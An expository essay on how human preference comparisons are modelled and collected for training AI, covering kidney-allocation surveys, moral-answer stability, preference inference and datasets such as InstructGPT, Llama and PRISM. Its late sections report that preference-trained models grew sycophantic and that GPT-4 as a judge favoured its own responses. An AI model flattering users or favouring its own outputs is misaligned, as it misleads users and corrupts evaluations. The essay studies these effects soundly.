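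A Bradley–Terry fit gave the first of these patients a weight of 1 and an otherwise identical patient with cancer a weight of 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthier patient about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that the ratio of the weights doesn't make saving him more than four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues say that using such weights to measure social benefit is arguably the main limitation of the kidney study. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the order of the patients but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. The algorithm made nearly the same matches, so the order mattered for breaking ties and the sizes of the weights made little difference. They declined to use the weights to choose between different numbers of transplants, because nobody had compared groups of different sizes, such as two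 patients of one kind with three of another.

Even as a tie-breaker, the survey greatly changed individual patients' chances of a match. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. With the survey weights, the overall rate stayed about the same, but the most favoured kind of patient was matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The weights mainly affected patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and don't recommend using these weights, partly because the participants were crowdworkers and a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors.

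The noise in the fitted model is also hard to interpret. As Noothigattu and colleagues note in their later paper on axioms, the model represents one person who perceives utilities imprecisely, but the kidney study pooled 289 people who may have disagreed with one another.

### How often people change their moral answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, for 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

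Participants in the second study gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs. In the most evenly divided case, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. The patients also differed in how many hours they could work. Overall, 53% of answers favoured the first patient.

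This study reports both kinds of variation for the same people and the same question, so we can use it to estimate the lasting disagreement, $\tau$. Answers from two different people differ about 50% of the time. The average consistency of 86% and its spread across participants imply that two answers from the same person differ about 20% of the time. Doubling the difference between these two rates gives a $\tau$ of about 0.6 on its scale from 0 to 1. Most of the division on this dilemma over two weeks was therefore lasting disagreement, although the estimate would be too high if some participants recognised the pair and repeated an earlier answer.

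The remaining changes don't seem to be accidental selections. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that differed from a person's usual one also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair just described, compared with 9.1 for usual answers. People changed their answers more often when a model fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. A random utility model would predict these results if the changes came from noise in close decisions.

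In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) interpret similar evidence differently. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that they changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the dilemma. Changes were more common on dilemmas that were difficult according to a person's fitted model, and the researchers conclude that instability is "not just 'random noise'". But noise also produces more changes on close decisions. Noise affects their measure of difficulty too, because Bradley–Terry weights are in units of the noise. Someone who answers erratically gets small weights, so every dilemma appears difficult for her. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size.

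Tracking how people decide gives better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues found that the choices of about half the participants, those whose answers to repeated dilemmas were more stable, came to depend on fewer features over the sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and started looking only at the most important feature. A developer would want to keep the first kind of change and discard the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

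Fitted models can exaggerate such changes. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session in the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Models fitted to simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error agreed on only 89%. Much of the apparent change between sessions therefore comes from estimating a model from 60 answers.

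Interviews can reveal changes of mind that a record of choices can't. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four participants, while reasoning about a feature, reversed their opinion on whether it was relevant. One came to treat the number of hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Others wanted more information and said it might change their judgement. For these people, at least, the first answer was not yet a considered judgement.

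### Separating what people want from how they err

A developer needs a theory of error to decide which changes to discard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't supply one. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. We observe only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

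The argument carries over to a reader who picks the couplets over the looser poem 73% of the time. Write her choice probability as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(k(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

where the utilities represent what she wants and $k$ represents how she acts on it. At least three accounts fit:

- She likes the couplets more by one unit, and $k = 1$, so she usually picks what she likes.
- She likes the looser poem more by one unit, and $k = -1$, so she usually picks what she dislikes.
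- She cares about neither poem and has a habit of picking couplets 73% of the time.

No further comparison can refute the second account, although it seems absurd, because reversing the signs of $k$ and every utility leaves every choice probability unchanged. An AI system that accepted this account would give her the poems she likes least.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and show that choosing the simplest theory doesn't help here. The reversed account is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds minus signs. The account based on habit may be shorter, because it needs no description of the person's wants beyond her behaviour. A realistic account is long because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment they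 cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what someone really thinks a box of chocolates is worth, an analyst would need to know how much the digits affect what she in particular would pay for chocolates.

Every random utility model therefore makes assumptions about how people err when they choose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that $k$ is positive and the same for every pair, and that no other influence systematically pushes people's choices away from what they want.

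But modest assumptions may be enough. We can be confident that a person would rather have 10 dollars than 1. If she takes the 10 dollars and the same $k$ applies to her other choices, then $k$ is positive and the reversed account is wrong. The kidney researchers relied on a similar assumption. They included patients who would supposedly lose years of life from a transplant, and threw out any session in which a participant gave such a patient the kidney, reasoning that nobody who was paying attention would do so. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that minimal assumptions of this kind, together with enough data, will let us infer the rest. They observe that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

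Experiments can test part of a theory of error. An analyst who suspects that people favour the option on the left can swap the options and measure the effect. The experiment can show that position changes choices, but the claim that it shouldn't is a normative assumption, which is safe only because almost everyone accepts it. Such tests are convincing for lapses of attention and quirks of layout, but less so where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A participant who passes over heavy drinkers may be applying her values about responsibility or a prejudice she would disown, and she would make the same choices either way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed even about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

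### Options that can't be ranked

Sometimes there may be no true preference for the comparison to reveal. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls two options incomparable by a given standard if no positive relation of value, such as "better than", holds between them. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post about her work, assumes that the only basic relations are better, worse and equally good, so two options are incomparable when none of the three holds. Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", which would make some of these options comparable. According to the post, comparison always needs a standard, such as taste or benefit to humanity. The post also distinguishes incomparable options from incommensurable values, which have no common unit of measurement. Justice and mercy may lack a common unit, but a just policy on punishment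 can still be clearly better for the legitimacy of the state than a merciful decision about a parking ticket.

Philosophers often argue for incomparability by imagining a small improvement. Suppose a reader can't say whether a moving poem is better than a funny one. When someone fixes a clumsy word in the moving poem, she agrees that the new version is better than the old one, but she still can't say that it is better than the funny poem. If the two original poems had been equal, even a tiny improvement should have made the moving one better than the funny one. That leaves incomparability or, on Chang's view, parity.

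Choice probabilities have trouble capturing incomparability. Suppose people split evenly between a moving poem and a funny one, and prefer a corrected version of the moving poem to the original 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that the corrected version also beats the funny poem 90% of the time. If the real figure is 52%, Bradley–Terry is wrong, but a random utility model with correlated noise can fit all three numbers. Readers' moods might swing between wanting to be moved and wanting to laugh, which would affect both versions of the moving poem equally and so cancel out when readers compare them. The same data fit readers who have a definite but changing preference and readers who find the poems incomparable and just pick one. An "I can't compare these" button would help tell them apart, provided that people use it for that purpose.

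The forum post applies the distinction to reward models. It argues that developers should ask annotators which answer is better for humanity, rather than score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and combine the scores, because the two have no common unit. Developers then don't need a conversion rate between the two scores, but each annotator has to make the trade-off in her head, with no record of how she made it. A commenter on the post objects that developers have no direct access to what benefits humanity. If two answers are incomparable even by that standard, a forced choice still puts them on a single scale.

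### Constructed preferences and stable values

Many psychologists think that people often have no preference on an unfamiliar question until they construct one while answering it. On this view, the woman with the two bets has no true ranking of them for pricing to distort. She ranks them differently when choosing and when pricing because choosing draws her attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws it to the size of the prize. It is also hard to explain why social security numbers influence the prices people give for chocolates if they already know what the chocolates are worth to them. If this view is right, collecting more comparisons would measure more precisely how people respond to a particular way of asking.

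The opposing view is that people have stable values, which noise and bias partly hide. Plott, one of the economists who confirmed the reversals, later proposed that people discover their underlying preferences through practice and feedback. The kidney studies give this view some support, since people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs and fairly consistent even on the hardest. The pricing experiments also give it some support. Dan Ariely and his colleagues found that arbitrary numbers shifted the prices people named, but nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two similar products. Comparisons have the advantage of recording that order without the arbitrary price level.

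However, consistent answers don't prove that people already had stable values, because someone can construct an answer once and then stick to it. A better test would vary the questions people see first. Suppose the patients in one group's first ten kidney dilemmas differ mainly in number of dependents, and those in another group's differ mainly in years of life gained. Both groups then judge the same mixed set. If people have stable values but answer noisily, the two groups should give similar answers once the effect of the opening questions has worn off. If people construct their preferences, each group could become consistent but still disagree with the other.

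Each view probably holds for some questions. Almost nobody needs to construct an opinion on whether a kidney should go to a patient who ranks higher on every relevant criterion, but someone who has never weighed three years of waiting against having an elderly dependent may well have to. The difference affects how a developer should treat two conflicting answers from the same person. If the conflict is noise, the developer should average them. If the person changed their mind after thinking it over, the later answer is the better guide. If the question format produced both answers, neither is a better guide than the other, and the developer's choice of format partly determines the result.

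Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices, since reasons could help tell these cases apart. But asking for reasons can also change people's views. When the interviewer asked why, two participants changed their minds about whether dependents should count.

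## What AI preference datasets record

Along with each choice, a developer can record details such as who answered, how strong their preference was, whether they would rather call a tie, and their written reasons. Developers differ widely in which of these details they collect, and they often discard some before training.

### From rankings to pairs

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using rankings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors scored individual responses from 1 to 7, then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The form encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

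"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" splits each ranking of responses into all of its pairs, which loses little information under Plackett–Luce. Shuffling the pairs from all the prompts together made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because a response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and let the network read each response only once. The loss averages over a prompt's pairs, so a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four, although it carries about three times as much information.

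The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and follow written priorities rather than report their own tastes. These priorities put helpfulness first when the contractors produced training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, a much more helpful response could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the topic wasn't high-stakes. The same contractor might therefore rank the same responses differently at different stages of the project, so the fitted utilities partly reflect OpenAI's instructions.

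The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, but a second group, hired without that screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Within this workforce, at least, it made little difference which contractors supplied the labels.

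*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early data, which came from conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two responses at each turn. For one dataset they picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and the workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. They also often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, which suggests they were judging how helpful a response looked.

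Anthropic trained reward models on the two datasets combined. A model trained on helpfulness alone predicted choice probabilities very well, while one trained on the mixture was slightly under-confident, as workers chose its higher-scored response more often than it predicted. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences.

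For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over 1.4 million pairwise comparisons. Annotators had to choose a response, then mark it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs. Annotators would probably have marked many of these pairs as ties if the form had allowed it. Meta also discarded any safety comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

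*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar form, but annotators could also improve the winning response. Some rankings therefore had three responses, with the edited version first. Meta trained only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better".

Discarding weak preferences can change the fitted utilities. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, two responses differ in utility by 1, and annotators mark one as "better" only when the difference they notice, noise included, exceeds 1. The stronger response wins 73% of all comparisons but 81% of those kept after filtering, so the fitted gap is 1.43. A true gap of 4 becomes 4.96. The filter increases small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones.

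### Datasets with more detail

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA collected three to five judgements for each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Annotators rated their preference on a six-level scale with no option for a tie, or marked neither response as valid, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They followed detailed guidelines, such as penalising answers in the wrong language and checking whether computer code had enough comments.

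As in their earlier dataset, the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair of responses. Suppose five people score a pair 3, 3, 2, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second response. The researchers would keep the first three scores and record the second response as "much better", although two of the five preferred the first.

Strength labels may also depend on the company that manages the annotators. Annotators managed by the vendor Scale AI mostly reported clear preferences, while the final scores for the multilingual data, which another vendor managed, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who assumes that "better" represents the same amount of utility in both groups could mistake a difference in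 training for a difference in utility.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to record disagreement. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's profile, which includes their own description of how an AI should behave. Participants also commented on each conversation as a whole.

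Other datasets collect some of the same details:

- MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used to study response times, asks separately about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. About 26% of its overall judgements are ties.
- The study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked 87 people which response they would prefer to receive. Besides the tie option and repeated questions described earlier, it gave them space for notes.
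- Chatbot Arena lets its users call a tie, as Lambert shows in his survey of interfaces.
- *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes annotators comparing several responses on a five-point scale. They also pick the response that would need the least editing.

The table matches each detail to a question that it helps answer.

| Detail | Question it helps answer | Where it appears |
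|---|---|---|
| Three or more responses judged together | Which response is the favourite when pairs split evenly? | InstructGPT, PRISM, Seed1.5-VL, part of Llama 3 |
| Annotator identity | Which preferences go together in one person? | PRISM, MultiPref, Chatbot Arena |
| Same person, same pair, twice | Do people waver or lastingly disagree? | Memory study |
| Several people per pair | How evenly do people split? | HelpSteer3, MultiPref |
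| Tie option | Does the annotator prefer either response? | InstructGPT, MultiPref, Chatbot Arena, memory study |
| Strength | How large does the difference seem? | Anthropic, Llama 2, Llama 3, HelpSteer3, MultiPref, PRISM, memory study |
| Written reasons or comments | What did the annotator notice? | HelpSteer3, MultiPref, PRISM, memory study |
| Separate criteria | Which quality decided the choice? | Anthropic, Llama 2, MultiPref, PRISM |
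| Request for the annotator's own preference | What does this person want? | PRISM, memory study |

Preference datasets often include strength labels but rarely repeat questions. As explained earlier, ties help separate indifference from firm disagreement, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that human preference datasets rarely let people express indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information about the two responses. PRISM comes closest to what a researcher needs to recover the mix of preferences, since it combines linked answers with more than two options.

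### One person, several formats

Even detailed records depend on how the question is asked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked with four chatbots at once, then ranked them, rated them and said how much they would pay for each. The chatbot a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, although they made both judgments about the same conversations, minutes apart.

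Ratings and hypothetical prices agreed on the best chatbot 72.3% of the time. Explicit judgements agreed with behavioural signals, such as which chatbot a person wrote to first or how much she wrote to it, only about 30–39% of the time. Two random picks from four chatbots would agree 25% of the time. A developer who used engagement records instead of comparisons would therefore often select a different chatbot.

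The same experiment tested whether it helps to know who gave each answer. The researchers trained one version of a Llama model on everyone's pooled preferences, and another that also learned a separate code for each person. After seeing one response from each of four chatbots, participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a version given a description of the user in its instructions 17.7%. Most of the improvement over the original model came from the pooled data. But the original study collected only about 46 ratings per person, so more data on each person might have increased the benefit of personalisation.

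### Why developers still use simple pairs

Pairwise comparisons don't require annotators to share a rating scale. One person's 70 may be another's 90, but both can say which poem they prefer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating answers on PRISM's slider is more demanding than choosing between them, and that the ratings are harder to compare across people, although researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. Choosing is also easier than writing a good answer. Meta checked 180 examples and found that its model's answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote, so it moved effort from writing to comparing.

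OpenAI used rankings to collect comparisons faster, while Meta used pairs to cover as many different prompts as possible. For the same amount of reading, a developer can get a ranking of eight responses to one prompt or a single comparison for each of four prompts. The ranking gives more information about that one prompt but leaves out the other three.

OpenAI's evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Part of that gain came from training on example answers, but training on human comparisons improved the results further. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that reward models trained on its pairs beat the previous best by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks.

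Better scores don't show that the pairs recorded the right thing, though. A "chosen" label records that people preferred a response, but not whether they found it clearer, longer or more flattering. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a response by 1.57. The models trained on preferences wrote longer responses and were more sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them too readily. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage.

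Published cost figures are incomplete. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about 23 pence per rated response. That figure includes the time spent on the survey but not platform fees. Developers may pay far more for specialists. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Collecting additional details also takes time, and he says developers don't often make extensive use of richer feedback, such as written critiques.

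### AI labels and automatic checks

Some developers replace the human annotator with another AI model. For example, GPT-4 supplied the judgements in the widely used dataset UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and similar ones, and that it picks the better response only 86% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that GPT-4's labels often conflict with a specialised reward model's, though we can't tell from that comparison which of the two is wrong.

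Comparing AI annotators' choices with people's is a more direct test. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples. AI annotators agreed with people about as often, and with one another more than 90% of the time.

An AI annotator can agree with people often and still lose information about how much they disagree. Suppose 73% of readers prefer the couplets and the AI always chooses them. It agrees with a randomly chosen reader 73% of the time, while two randomly chosen readers agree with each other only 61% of the time. The AI therefore looks like the better annotator, but its labels turn a 73–27 split into a unanimous preference, and a reward model trained on them would keep widening the gap between the two options' rewards.

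*PRISM-X* shows that such an annotator can reproduce overall preferences while often misjudging those of individuals. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations the participant had ranked. The popularity scores fitted to its rankings correlated almost perfectly with those fitted to the human rankings. But GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the participant's own ratings. When GPT-4o also had to hold the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

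For some tasks, developers can label pairs without a person or an AI judge. Lambert's example pairs a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. A program can also check whether a response obeys an instruction to use only lowercase letters. These labels are cheap and reliable because the questions have right answers, but they can't show which goldfish poem people like. Adding mistakes to good responses works less well. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* warns that the reward model tends to learn the difference between edited and original text. The edited winning responses in Llama 3's data could create the same problem.

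### Written rules and undisclosed data

Written principles are another substitute. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model judges responses against a list of them. A rubric is more specific and breaks the judgement into items such as factual accuracy and clear language. Either can make labels more consistent, but someone still has to decide what belongs on the list and which item takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's rule about when helpfulness outweighs truthfulness is one such decision.

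People's principles may be stable without determining what they choose in particular cases. Of the participants who returned for *PRISM-X*, 92% agreed that the description they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. But in the original study, the general importance participants gave to qualities such as creativity correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing particular responses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task might explain the weak correlation, but a developer who had only the general statements would still have trouble predicting the choices.

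Outsiders can rarely check how companies combine these methods. Lambert says that developers normally keep their instructions to annotators private, and that contracts often prevent them from releasing the data. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them. Its *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave, but he says outsiders can't trace how that document is carried through the annotators' labels into the trained model. He considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of open human preference data released with an account of how it was collected.

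Published evidence suggests that when developers use AI labels and rubrics, people often still make judgements at another step. *TaP* used people to check its AI annotators. The Seed1.5-VL developers had reward models suggest rankings before people judged the responses, which saves time but may lead people to accept the suggestion. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Human comparisons are also sold as a way to evaluate models. According to Lambert, the company behind Chatbot Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to other firms.
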